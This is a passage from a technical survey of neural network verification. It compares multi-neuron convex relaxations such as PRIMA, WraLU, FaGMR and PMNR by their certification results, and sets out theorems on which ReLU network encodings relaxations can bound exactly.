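However, the method can miss some inequalities of the exact hull, because each tilt combines only two inequalities of one polytope. Two are enough in three dimensions, where each side of the hull touches at least three vertices, so at least two of them belong to the same polytope, say P. If the side touches P along an edge, its inequality is a combination of the two inequalities that meet at that edge. In four dimensions, a side can touch two vertices of P and two of Q. At least three inequalities meet at an edge of a four-dimensional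 polytope, and the side's inequality may have to combine all of them.

Müller and colleagues prove that the method is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions, which covers the first lifting step for pairs of neurons. PRIMA normally uses groups of three, for which even the smallest hulls have four dimensions, so the guarantee does not apply.

If each polytope has at most n_a inequalities and n_v vertices, the worst-case time to compute one hull grows as n_v·n_a⁴. Tilting can produce on the order of n_a² candidates, and the deletion step may compare every pair. The time per hull is polynomial in the size of the two polytopes, but the number of hulls roughly doubles with each neuron added to the group. In practice, PRIMA takes less than 50 milliseconds for a group of four ReLUs.

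### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so no split makes them linear. PRIMA splits the neuron's range at a point c and encloses the curve on each side between two straight lines chosen by DeepPoly's rules. It picks the c that minimizes the area of the neuron's relaxation. The lifting steps are then the same as for ReLU.

For the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z between −2 and 2, DeepPoly's two lines are parallel, with a slope of about 0.105, and lie 0.34 apart vertically. If we split at z = 0, the same rules enclose each half of the curve in a triangle. The hull of the two triangles is still 0.34 high at z = 0 but shrinks to zero at both ends, so its area is half that of the region between the parallel lines.

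The lines only approximate the sigmoid or tanh curve they enclose, so even an exact hull algorithm would give an approximate relaxation. It would also be very slow, because the number of vertices doubles with each output that the method adds. This happens because the lines allow an interval of outputs at each point of a piece, while a ReLU has only one possible output there. Müller and colleagues report that the direct computation can take minutes for three sigmoid or tanh neurons, while their method takes 10 milliseconds. Max pooling is simpler because its output is linear wherever one particular input is the largest.

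### What PRIMA certified

PRIMA first tries to prove a property with DeepPoly or a GPU version of it. If that fails, it solves an LP with the joint constraints. If that also fails, it tightens the bounds on individual neurons and encodes some neurons exactly with a MILP.

In January 2022, Müller and colleagues published results for the networks on which Singh and colleagues had tested kPoly in 2019. The table keeps the older network names and gives the number of images certified out of the first 1,000, with the mean time per image. The last column counts the images without a known counterexample.

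| Network | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | No counterexample known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 369 (171 s) | 384 (759 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 574 (187 s) | 601 (403 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 347 (477 s) | 436 (55 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
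| MNIST ConvBig | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (5.5 s) | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 458 (16 s) | 481 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 459 (346 s) | not reported | 482 (128 s) | 550 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 245 (91 s) | not reported | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

PRIMA certifies the most images on every network. On the first five, which had no robust training, it certifies 44 to 204 more than the better of the two earlier verifiers. The times should be compared with more caution because the OptC2V figures come from the original publication, as its code was never released. PRIMA was also slower than kPoly on two of the networks. It settles every image on the ResNet, but training had made that network easy enough to verify that a full MILP could also handle it.

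More than 300 images remain undecided on each of the two networks with layers of 100 neurons, although some may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

The kPoly experiments did not show how much of the gain came from joint constraints and how much from solvers that tightened the other bounds. PRIMA tested this on the first 100 images for the 6×100 network. The network classifies 99 of them correctly, and 9 of those have a known counterexample.

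| Additional refinement | Triangles only | With groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 (3 s) | 28 (17 s) |
| LPs tighten the bounds on hidden neurons | 27 (24 s) | 45 (99 s) |
| MILPs also tighten the second layer's bounds | not reported | 54 (115 s) |
| A MILP also encodes neurons in the last two layers | not reported | 60 (189 s) |

Joint constraints certify 7 more images on their own and 18 more once LPs tighten the hidden neurons' bounds. The two techniques help each other because tighter neuron bounds shrink the input regions from which PRIMA builds its joint constraints. Exact encodings raise the total from 45 to 60 images, but without matching results for the triangle relaxation, we can't tell how many of those 60 would need joint constraints. Groups of four neurons certified no more images than groups of three in this test and took about eight times as long with the same settings.

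Another experiment compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, the GPU-based branch-and-bound method that forms part of α,β-CROWN, using 100 CIFAR-10 images on each of two convolutional networks. On the smaller network, with about 6,200 neurons, PRIMA certified 57 images at 53 seconds each, and β-CROWN certified 43 at 209 seconds. On the larger one, with about 16,600 neurons, β-CROWN certified 46 images and PRIMA certified 43. PRIMA's LP solver ran on a CPU, which Müller and colleagues identify as its main bottleneck on large networks.

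On each of eight digit classifiers with sigmoid or tanh activations, PRIMA certified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. The largest gain was on a nine-layer tanh network, from 18 images to 52, but the mean time rose from 0.4 seconds to 186 seconds. On the fully connected networks, PRIMA also refined the bounds on individual neurons, so only part of the gain there is due to joint constraints. Within a few minutes, PRIMA could also analyse a network with more than 100,000 neurons that computes steering angles for self-driving cars.

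### Building the upper sides directly

WraLU, a 2024 method by Ma and colleagues, avoids computing intermediate hulls. It keeps the lower sides of the separate triangles, which are also the lower sides of the joint hull. It finds upper sides by taking each inequality of the input region and subtracting the largest multiple of an output that the region's vertices allow.

One inequality for the diamond with its top cut off is a + b + 2 ≥ 0. WraLU first subtracts a multiple of y₁ from the left side. The vertex (2, 0) allows a multiple of up to 4/2 = 2, and (0.8, 1.2) allows up to 4/0.8 = 5. The inequality holds at both vertices with the smaller multiple, which gives a + b + 2 − 2y₁ ≥ 0. For y₂, the vertices (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, 1.2) both allow a multiple of up to 2. Subtracting 2y₂ gives 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ a + b + 2, the same joint inequality that PRIMA finds.

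Sometimes WraLU cannot subtract any multiple of the output without violating the constraint at a vertex. It then subtracts a multiple of the difference between the output and its pre-activation. Starting from the constraint b ≤ 1.2, this gives the triangle's upper line, y₂ ≤ 0.375b + 0.75.

WraLU computes the vertices of the input region only once. Each inequality of the region leads to at most one upper inequality, so the list stays short. But because WraLU only ever subtracts, it misses sides of the hull that require adding a multiple of an output. Ma and colleagues give the example of a region with a ≥ −1, b ≥ −1 and a + b ≤ 2. The exact hull includes the inequality

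3y₂ ≤ 2 − a + 2b + y₁

and its mirror image. WraLU finds neither, and its constraints reduce to the two separate triangles over the original region. At a = b = 0 and y₁ = 0, they allow y₂ to reach 0.75, while the exact hull allows only 2/3.

The order in which WraLU adds the outputs can affect the result. A variant called WraLUX runs the method in two opposite orders and keeps both sets of constraints. Ma and colleagues compared the hull methods on random input regions. The table shows their average results, with each volume expressed as a multiple of the exact hull's volume.

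| Method | Volume, three neurons | Inequalities, three neurons | Inequalities, four neurons | Time, four neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 1 | 394 | about 38,000 | 596 s |
| Separate triangles | 15 | 9 | 12 | 0.03 ms |
| PRIMA's method | 4.1 | 53 | 282 | 21 ms |
| WraLU | 2.1 | 39 | 80 | 0.8 ms |
| WraLUX | 1.5 | 72 | 152 | 1.0 ms |

The volumes probably overstate WraLU's advantage, because PRIMA's code accepts only regions whose bounding inequalities have coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, and each random region had to be enlarged to that form first. Regions inside a verifier already have that form. The number of inequalities WraLU produces also depends on the input region. When the random regions for three neurons had more sides, WraLU produced 93 inequalities and PRIMA's method produced 52.

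Computing hulls faster makes less difference to the verifier as a whole. Ma and colleagues put WraLU into PRIMA and ran it on 100 images for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, using groups of four neurons. The number of joint constraints fell from 40.3 million to 15.4 million, and the time spent computing hulls fell by more than half. But that computation had taken only about a tenth of the total running time, and the LPs became only 16% faster. Total running time fell by 18%, and both versions certified 59 images.

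WraLU's results on other networks were mixed. On a digit classifier with two wide layers, it raised the number of certified images from 67 to 74 and took 9% less time. On a large convolutional network for the same task, the number fell from 48 to 44. Numerical problems were common on the large networks, where an LP may contain hundreds of thousands of constraints.

### Hulls for other activation functions

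The 2024 paper also outlines how to treat sigmoid and tanh. It encloses the curve between functions with two linear pieces each, then uses those pieces in place of the ReLU's. *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) covers this wider class of functions, for which earlier work had mostly offered separate methods. Its method, WraAct, handles groups of up to eight neurons in under ten seconds and produces about half as many constraints on average as earlier approximations. In a test on 100 images, it certified up to 20 more than PRIMA.

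For ReLU groups, WraLU is the fastest joint method in these comparisons and WraLUX is the tightest of the fast approximations. According to the *WraAct* project page, WraLU is optimised for networks that use only ReLU, and WraAct is recommended for sigmoid, tanh, max pooling and mixed networks. A newer Python library, *Wraact*, supports seven activation types and reportedly runs in less than a millisecond. All of these figures come from the group that developed the tools.

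## Which neurons are worth bounding together?

A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 161,700 groups of three. PRIMA takes 10 milliseconds to compute joint constraints for three sigmoid or tanh neurons, so computing them for every group would take about 27 minutes for that layer alone. The LP would then have millions of constraints. A verifier can use only a small share of the groups, and it has to choose them before it is clear which ones will tighten the bound on the output.

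### Fixed rules in k-ReLU and PRIMA

Singh and colleagues group neurons with large triangle relaxations together. They either keep the groups separate or, in 5-ReLU, take sets of five neurons and form ten overlapping groups of three from each set.

PRIMA uses much larger sets. Müller and colleagues divide a layer into sets of n_s neurons, then choose groups within each set so that any two groups share at most s neurons. According to *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (Tang, Zheng and Liu, 2023), PRIMA's code defaults to n_s = 70 and s = 1. With s = 1, any two neurons can appear together in at most one group. In a set of 100, each group of three that contains a given neuron uses up two of its 99 possible partners, so the neuron can belong to at most 49 groups. The set therefore has at most 1,633 groups (100 · 49/3, rounded down).

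The table compares the rules for 100 unstable neurons, which form 4,950 pairs.

| Rule | Groups of three | Pairs that share a group |
|---|---|---|
| All possible groups | 161,700 | 4,950 |
| PRIMA, one set of 100, s = 1 | at most 1,633 | at most 4,899 |
| PRIMA, sets of 70 and 30, s = 1 | at most 933 | at most 2,799 |
| k-ReLU, sets of five | 200 | 200 |
| k-ReLU, separate groups | 33 | 99 |

With a single set of 100 neurons, about 1% of the groups can cover 99% of the pairs. Limiting overlap mostly loses constraints that involve three particular outputs at once, such as the one that removed the last quarter of the error in the earlier three-neuron example.

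Müller and colleagues tuned n_s by experiment, using 50 or 100 on ReLU networks and 10 on sigmoid and tanh networks. Tang and colleagues object that one setting may not suit every problem, or even every layer of the same network.

### Estimating a group's volume

Some groups add nothing to the relaxation. Tang and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose pre-activations lie in [−1, 1], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. The bounds on sums and differences cut nothing off the box, so the joint hull of each pair is no tighter than the two neurons' separate triangle relaxations. Grouping neuron 3 with neuron 1 and then with neuron 2 already gives all three triangles, so also grouping neurons 1 and 2 does not tighten the relaxation.

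Their tool, FaGMR, tries to avoid such groups by preferring hulls with a small volume. Finding the exact volume would require the hull itself, so FaGMR brackets it between two estimates. Let P be the region of pre-activations for a group of k ReLUs with bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. Each output lies between 0 and uᵢ, so the hull fits inside a prism with base P, and its volume is at most

Vol(P) · u₁ · … · u_k.

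For the lower estimate, FaGMR uses the fact that a convex set in d dimensions fills at least 1/d! of the smallest box around it. The hull has 2k dimensions, so its volume is at least

(u₁ − l₁)u₁ · … · (u_k − l_k)u_k / (2k)!.

For each neuron, FaGMR goes through all the groups that contain it and keeps a list. If a group's upper estimate is no larger than the largest lower estimate on the list, the group replaces the whole list. If its lower estimate is at least as large as the smallest upper estimate on the list, FaGMR drops the group. Otherwise, FaGMR adds it to the list. FaGMR then computes hulls for every group that remains on at least one neuron's list. The result can depend on the order of the groups, because a group that replaces the list may remove groups smaller than itself.

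In another example from Tang and colleagues, neurons A, B and C have pre-activations a between −1 and 1, b between −2 and 2, and c between −1/2 and 1/2. The verifier also knows that a and b differ by at most 1, and that a and c differ by at most 1/2. The hull for A and B has a volume of at least 2/3, while the hull for A and C has a volume of at most 1/2, so under the volume rule the pair with C replaces the pair with B on A's list.

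But the input region for C and A is an exact half-size copy of the region for A and B, and so is its hull. Joint treatment therefore improves on the separate triangles by the same proportion in both cases. The hull's volume depends heavily on the neurons' ranges, and a small hull is not necessarily much tighter than the triangles it replaces. k-ReLU's rule has the opposite preference because it favors large triangles, which come from neurons with wide ranges on both sides of zero.

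### What the volume rule saves

FaGMR is a version of PRIMA with a different rule for grouping neurons, so comparing the two tools isolates the effect of that rule. Tang and colleagues compared FaGMR with PRIMA on its default settings and with PRIMA using all possible groups of three neurons. Each cell in the last three columns lists, in order, the number of images certified, the average number of groups and the mean time per image.

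| Network | ε | Images | PRIMA, all groups | PRIMA, default | FaGMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 0.026 | 979 | 970 (46, 53 s) | 970 (37, 47 s) | 970 (26, 40 s) |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 947 | 891 (1,500, 97 s) | 911 (338, 62 s) | 911 (139, 58 s) |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 972 | 959 (1,600, 107 s) | 958 (1,500, 69 s) | 959 (877, 58 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.03 | 929 | 922 (366, 115 s) | 924 (259, 90 s) | 926 (126, 97 s) |
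| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4/255 | 471 | 452 (3,000, 49 s) | 452 (2,300, 35 s) | 452 (1,400, 24 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed | 2/255 | 312 | 288 (15,400, 650 s) | 295 (2,400, 252 s) | 295 (1,800, 224 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet2b | 1/255 | 161 | mostly out of memory | 158 (7,000, 408 s) | 158 (1,100, 199 s) |

FaGMR uses fewer groups than PRIMA on every network and never certifies fewer images. In the few cases where it certifies more, the difference equals the number of images on which PRIMA ran out of memory, except for a single image on the 6×200 network. Tang and colleagues report an average time saving of 11.2% over default PRIMA. The saving reaches 51% on ResNet2b, but FaGMR is slower on ConvBig.

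The saving is modest because the LPs take most of the time. On the 5×100 network at ε = 0.026, FaGMR cut the total time for generating constraints from 6,400 to 2,800 seconds but spent 350 seconds choosing groups, which takes PRIMA less than a second. The LPs took 39,000 seconds with PRIMA's groups and 35,800 with FaGMR's. Choosing groups could also take longer on harder problems, because FaGMR must estimate the volume for every candidate group, and a layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 candidates.

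These problems were probably much easier than the ones in PRIMA's own tests. FaGMR certified 911 of the 947 images that the 9×100 network classified correctly. PRIMA's tests included what appears to be the same network, which Müller and colleagues renamed 8×100 after its number of hidden layers. That network also classified 947 images correctly, but at the same ε only 820 of them had no known counterexample, so at most 820 could be certified. The two studies must have set up the problem differently, perhaps by scaling the pixels differently. On the 5×100 network, the average image had only 46 possible groups of three, so very few neurons were unstable.

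Tang and colleagues also compared FaGMR with two general verifiers, ERAN and α,β-CROWN, on three networks. The ERAN comparison largely repeated the earlier one, because ERAN used PRIMA's constraints with the default grouping. FaGMR certified one more image in total than ERAN and took 15.2% less time on average. It certified 46.7% more images than α,β-CROWN and took 43.1% less time. Tang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in certified images to α,β-CROWN's single-neuron relaxations. But α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs and can use extra time to split a problem further, and they ran it on a CPU with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

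### Joint bounds for only two or three neurons

FaGMR still computes hulls for hundreds or thousands of groups. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, by Shmuel and Katz, presents PMNR, which bounds only one group of two or three neurons at a time. PMNR runs DeepPoly first and continues only if DeepPoly fails to prove the property.

PMNR chooses neurons by adapting a branching heuristic, a rule that branch-and-bound uses to decide which neuron to split. Such rules already favor neurons whose relaxation loosens the output bound. For each unstable neuron, PMNR computes linear bounds on the network's output separately for the active and the inactive state. It combines these bounds into an estimated output range, whose width is the neuron's score. PMNR then takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

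PMNR doesn't compute a hull for this group. It fixes the direction of each joint constraint in advance and looks only for the best constant t in

c₁(y₁ − w₁z₁) + … + c_d(y_d − w_d z_d) ≤ t.

Here zᵢ and yᵢ are a neuron's input and output, wᵢ is the slope of one of its single-neuron lines, and each cᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, with at least two nonzero. For d neurons, this leaves 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To find t, PMNR splits the neurons into their active and inactive states, bounds the left side in each case by solving a dual problem approximately, and keeps the loosest result.

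A single constraint of this kind is enough for the toy network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs lie between −2 and 2. The upper line of each triangle has slope 1/2, so we need an upper bound on

(y₁ − z₁/2) + (y₂ − z₂/2).

Each bracket equals z/2 if its neuron is active and −z/2 if inactive. The four cases give x₁, x₂, −x₂ and −x₁, none of which can exceed 2. So t = 2, and y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 4. The lower bound on the network's output rises from −6 to the exact value, −4.

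Finally, PMNR adds the joint constraints to LPs that tighten the bounds on individual neurons. It works forwards through the layers, then backwards from the conditions a counterexample must meet. If the bounds contradict each other, no counterexample exists. Otherwise PMNR can choose neurons again and repeat the process, for up to ten rounds in the main experiments.

### Results in a complete verifier

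Shmuel and Katz built PMNR into Marabou, a complete verifier that alternates between tightening bounds and splitting cases. They used PMNR in place of DeepPoly only for the initial bounds, because running PMNR after every split would have taken too long. They also tested a version that groups consecutive neurons in every layer to compute joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons.

The test used 344 robustness queries on MNIST classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. The table gives the number of queries solved, by proof or counterexample, and the mean time over the solved queries.

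| Activations | Hidden neurons | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers | 500 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers | 800 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers | 392 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 511 | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 586 | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
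| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 280 | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| Total | | 344 | 202 (751 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) |

PMNR solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, 65 of them on the eight-layer leaky ReLU network. DeepPoly's count for the four networks with piecewise-linear activations is given as 156 of 272 queries in the paper's text but 174 in its table, and the table's figure agrees with the total of 202. The mean times cover different sets of queries, so they don't measure how much faster one method is on the same problem. DeepPoly was faster than PMNR on many easy queries.

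Bounding nearly all neurons was usually too slow. But on the network with bilinear and softmax activations, it solved all 36 queries, seven more than PMNR, so selecting only a few neurons can lose useful constraints.

Further tests suggest that adding some joint constraints matters more than adding many. When PMNR ran one round instead of ten, and so used only one group of two or three neurons, it still solved 298 queries, with a mean time of 451 seconds. A similar LP method without joint constraints solved 194, fewer than DeepPoly did alone. That comparison may not completely isolate the effect of the joint constraints, since PMNR also tunes the slopes of its single-neuron lines.

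The evidence for the selection rule is weaker. When PMNR chose a layer and its neurons at random, it solved 273 queries, compared with 301 using the rule. The whole difference came from the networks that combine ReLU with either sign and max or bilinear and softmax. On the leaky ReLU networks, random choice solved just as many in total. Singh and colleagues found something similar for k-ReLU, where random groups certified only one image fewer.

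All six networks are small and fully connected, and 144 of the 344 queries concern a single image at four perturbation sizes. The selection rule showed an advantage only on queries among these 144. Shmuel and Katz wrote the all-neuron baseline using their own method for finding joint bounds, so its long running times don't show how PRIMA would have performed. They leave comparisons with PRIMA and k-ReLU, and tests beyond MNIST, to future work.

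## Which functions can a ReLU network encode and still be bounded exactly?

Many different ReLU networks compute the same function, and a relaxation can be exact for one of them and loose for another. Take the ramp that equals 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 and stays at 1 from x = 1 onwards. Two networks that compute it are

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)  and  1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between −1 and 2, the function's true range is [0, 1]. On the network with the subtraction, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] and the triangle relaxation gives [−1/3, 4/3]. On the nested network, both methods give exactly [0, 1], because the inner ReLU cuts off values below 0 and the outer one cuts off values above 1.

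Salman and colleagues measured gaps for particular trained networks, which leaves open whether other networks for the same functions would be easier to bound. Baader and colleagues asked more generally whether, for a given function and relaxation, there is any ReLU network that computes the function and that the relaxation bounds exactly. If there is none, no training method can produce an exactly bounded network for that function and relaxation.

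### Definitions and results

A network encodes a function if the two agree on every input in the domain. Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if its lower and upper bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every box inside the domain. Requiring the same network to work for all boxes fits robustness verification, where each image has its own box.

A function is continuous piecewise linear if it has no jumps and its domain splits into finitely many pieces on which it is affine. Every ReLU network computes such a function. A convex function, such as ReLU, bends only upwards. A function of one input is monotone if it never decreases or never increases. For several inputs, we can take monotone to mean that raising any input never lowers the output.

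Two evaluations give the exact range of a monotone function over a box, because the minimum is at the corner where every input has its lowest value and the maximum is at the opposite corner. A relaxation that is loose on such a function therefore fails on an easy problem.

The table shows whether every function in a class has some encoding for which the relaxation is exact. "Open" marks the cases that Baader and colleagues did not settle.

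| Inputs | Relaxation | All piecewise linear | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Interval arithmetic | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One | DeepPoly, lower slope 0 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | DeepPoly, lower slope 1 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Triangle | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Multi-neuron, whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several | Triangle | No | No | No | No |

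The DeepPoly rows use the same lower slope for every unstable neuron, whereas the real verifier chooses between 0 and 1 for each one.

### Functions of one input

Interval arithmetic can bound monotone functions exactly because an increasing piecewise linear function is a constant plus a sum of ramps, one for each piece. If we encode each ramp in the nested form, its interval bounds are exact. All the ramps are lowest at the left end of the input interval and highest at the right end, so adding their bounds gives exact bounds on the function.

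Interval arithmetic cannot give exact bounds on every interval for a ReLU network whose function falls and then rises. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that if a ReLU network with one real input has the same output at two different inputs, then the interval bounds include that output on some smaller interval strictly between them. The function |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1, so for any network that computes it, the bounds must reach 1 on some interval where |x| is always less than 1. For the same reason, no network can classify the points −2, 0 and 2 as negative, positive and negative so that interval arithmetic proves the labels within every radius below 1 of each point.

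DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can both bound |x| exactly, but DeepPoly depends more on the encoding. Baader and colleagues write a convex function with bends at x₁, x₂ and so on as

b + cx + γ₁·ReLU(±(x − x₁)) + γ₂·ReLU(±(x − x₂)) + …,

where each γᵢ is positive and equals the increase in slope at that bend. The signs determine whether each ReLU is active to the right or to the left of its bend. Any choice of signs works if b and c change to match, because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). A function with k bends therefore has 2ᵏ encodings of this form.

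The triangle relaxation is exact for all of these functions. Since the weights γᵢ are positive, the lower sides of the triangles add up to the function itself, and the upper sides add up to the straight line between the function's values at the two ends of the interval. The region between them is the convex hull of the function's graph, which has the same minimum and maximum as the function.

With a lower slope of 0, DeepPoly bounds every unstable ReLU below by 0, so only the linear part remains in the lower bound. The encodings −x + 2·ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) both equal |x|, but for x between −1 and 1 DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −1 for the first and the exact minimum of 0 for the second. Baader and colleagues prove that, for each convex function, exactly one encoding without a separate linear term gives exact bounds. A lower slope of 1 can bound the same class of functions exactly,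 because rewriting each ReLU(x) as x + ReLU(−x) turns its bounds into those of slope 0.

A one-layer encoding of a non-convex function needs some negative weights. The upper line of one triangle then combines with the lower side of another, which is how the ramp's range grew to [−1/3, 4/3]. The nested encoding avoids this for the ramp, but we can't tell from these results whether every piecewise linear function has an encoding that can be bounded exactly.

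A multi-neuron relaxation of the whole layer can bound any piecewise linear function of one input exactly, without a special encoding. One hidden layer can represent such a function, with a ReLU at each bend and a weight equal to the change in slope. The network's output is linear in the values of this layer, so its bounds over the layer's joint convex hull are exact. For the ramp, the hull includes the constraint that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The result assumes that a single group contains every neuron in the layer, so PRIMA's groups of three or four neurons do not guarantee exact bounds for a function with many bends.

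### Why no encoding of the maximum works

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot bound even max(x₁, x₂) exactly on every box, although the function is both convex and monotone. The usual encoding, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square, where the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every other finite ReLU network that encodes this function also has loose bounds on some box.

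Suppose that some network computes the maximum and that the triangle relaxation is exact for it on every box. The maximum bends only along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Neurons may also switch between active and inactive along other lines, as long as their effects cancel in the output. But a finite network has only finitely many such lines, so some point on the diagonal lies on none of them. In a small enough box around this point, each neuron is always active, always inactive, or switches exactly on the diagonal. The computed pre-activation bounds also become exact as the box shrinks to the point, so the verifier identifies every stable neuron once the box is small enough.

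We can now simplify the network inside this box. Shifting and stretching both inputs in the same way shifts and stretches their maximum too, so we may assume that the point is the origin and that the box contains the unit square. Write z = x₁ − x₂. The pre-activation of a neuron that switches on the diagonal is zero there and linear on each side, so it has the form γz + α·ReLU(z). Applying another ReLU gives

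ReLU(γz + α·ReLU(z)) = γ′z + α′·ReLU(z)

for some new numbers γ′ and α′. Two nested ReLUs have become one ReLU and a linear term. For a function of z with a single bend, the triangle relaxation of this simpler form is already the convex hull of the graph. The simplification therefore never makes the bounds looser.

Repeating this step layer by layer reduces the whole network to

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

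Only one choice of coefficients makes this expression equal the maximum. The value at the origin gives b = 0. Where x₁ < x₂, the output must be x₂, so w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Where x₁ > x₂, the output must be x₁, so α = 1. These coefficients give the usual encoding, whose upper bound is 1.5. The original network's bound cannot be tighter than this, which contradicts the assumption that it was exact.

Adding neurons or layers can change where the relaxation is loose, but close enough to some point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, every encoding of max(x₁, x₂) has a relaxation at least as loose as that of x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On a small square there with side length s, the upper bound is too high by at least s/2.

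The same limit applies to DeepPoly and interval arithmetic because they are looser than the triangle relaxation. It does not apply to the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues, which are exact for this function on the unit square.

The theorem rules out exact bounds but allows almost exact ones. *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, proves that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any positive tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the true range on every box. Baader and colleagues still consider exact encodings important because the approximating networks must keep getting wider as the tolerance shrinks, and because interval methods do badly on realistic networks.

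Depth also matters for such approximations. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with target outputs alternating between 1 and −1. With nine such points, no network with one hidden layer can both match all the targets and let interval arithmetic prove the correct sign within a distance of 1/2 of every point.

### Clipping the output

Mao and colleagues obtained a positive result for the most precise layerwise relaxation, which they call P1. It takes the convex hull of each layer's graph, including both stable and unstable neurons, over all inputs that the constraints on earlier layers allow. It has no constraints linking non-adjacent layers.

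Their Theorem 5.1 states that for any ReLU network f and any convex polytope X of allowed inputs, there is another network g that equals f on X and for which P1 gives the exact minimum and maximum over X. ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function, so Corollary 5.2 extends the result to all such functions, with any number of inputs.

To construct g for a network with one output, let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of f on X. We add a final stage that takes the output y of f and computes

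m + p − q,  where p = ReLU(y − m) and q = ReLU(y − n).

This is the ramp again, now rising from m to n. It leaves every value between m and n unchanged, so g equals f on X. The relaxation of f may allow values of y outside this range, but the final stage removes them. The pre-activation of p is always n − m higher than that of q. Since ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, every true state satisfies

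0 ≤ p − q ≤ n − m.

These inequalities are linear, so they also hold on the convex hull that P1 uses. The relaxed output therefore stays between m and n, even if the bounds on f are loose. The function reaches both m and n, so they are exact bounds.

The construction proves that g exists but is not a verification algorithm, because building g requires the exact bounds that a verifier is trying to find. Mao and colleagues say it is not practical. The construction adds only two ReLUs per output, whereas the abstract of the conference version mentions a polynomial number of extra neurons. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step.

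### One box or every box

Mao and colleagues contrast their theorem with the failure of single-neuron relaxations on the maximum. But Theorem 5.1 fixes the input region before choosing the network, while Baader and colleagues require one network to work for every box. For a single fixed box, even interval arithmetic can be exact if we write the final stage in the nested form

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m)).

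Suppose interval arithmetic has bounded y between L and U, where L ≤ m and U ≥ n. The inner ReLU then lies between 0 and U − m, and the outer one between 0 and n − m, so the output lies between m and n, as required. Interval arithmetic can therefore exploit the clipping of a network's output to its known range, without a multi-neuron relaxation.

For the maximum on the unit square, the nested stage simplifies to 1 − ReLU(1 − y), with y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This clips y at 1, which lowers the triangle relaxation's upper bound from 1.5 to the exact value of 1. If both inputs instead range from 0 to 1/2, clipping at 1 has no effect on the upper bound, which is 0.75 although the true maximum is 0.5. Clipping at 0.5 would make the bound exact on this smaller box, but the network would no longer compute the maximum on the whole unit square.

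Multi-neuron relaxations do have an advantage when one network must work for every box, as the maximum function shows. Mao and colleagues analyse max(x₁, x₂), written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), using a relaxation that is much weaker than P1 and relates the output of one neuron to all the inputs of its layer. This relaxation gives exact bounds on the unit square. The bounds are also exact on any smaller box inside it, because the relaxation is the convex hull of the true states and the network's output is linear in them. For more inputs, the network can compute max(x₁, x₂), then the maximum of that and x₃, and so on. Each new input varies independently of the maximum so far, so the bounds remain exact at every step.

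P1 is exact on every box for any network with a single hidden layer, which covers all piecewise linear functions of one input. Functions of two or more inputs can require a second hidden layer. Theorem 5.1 shows that each of these functions has a suitable network for any chosen input region, but it leaves open whether one network could work for all boxes.

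## Can any multi-neuron relaxation remove the gap altogether?

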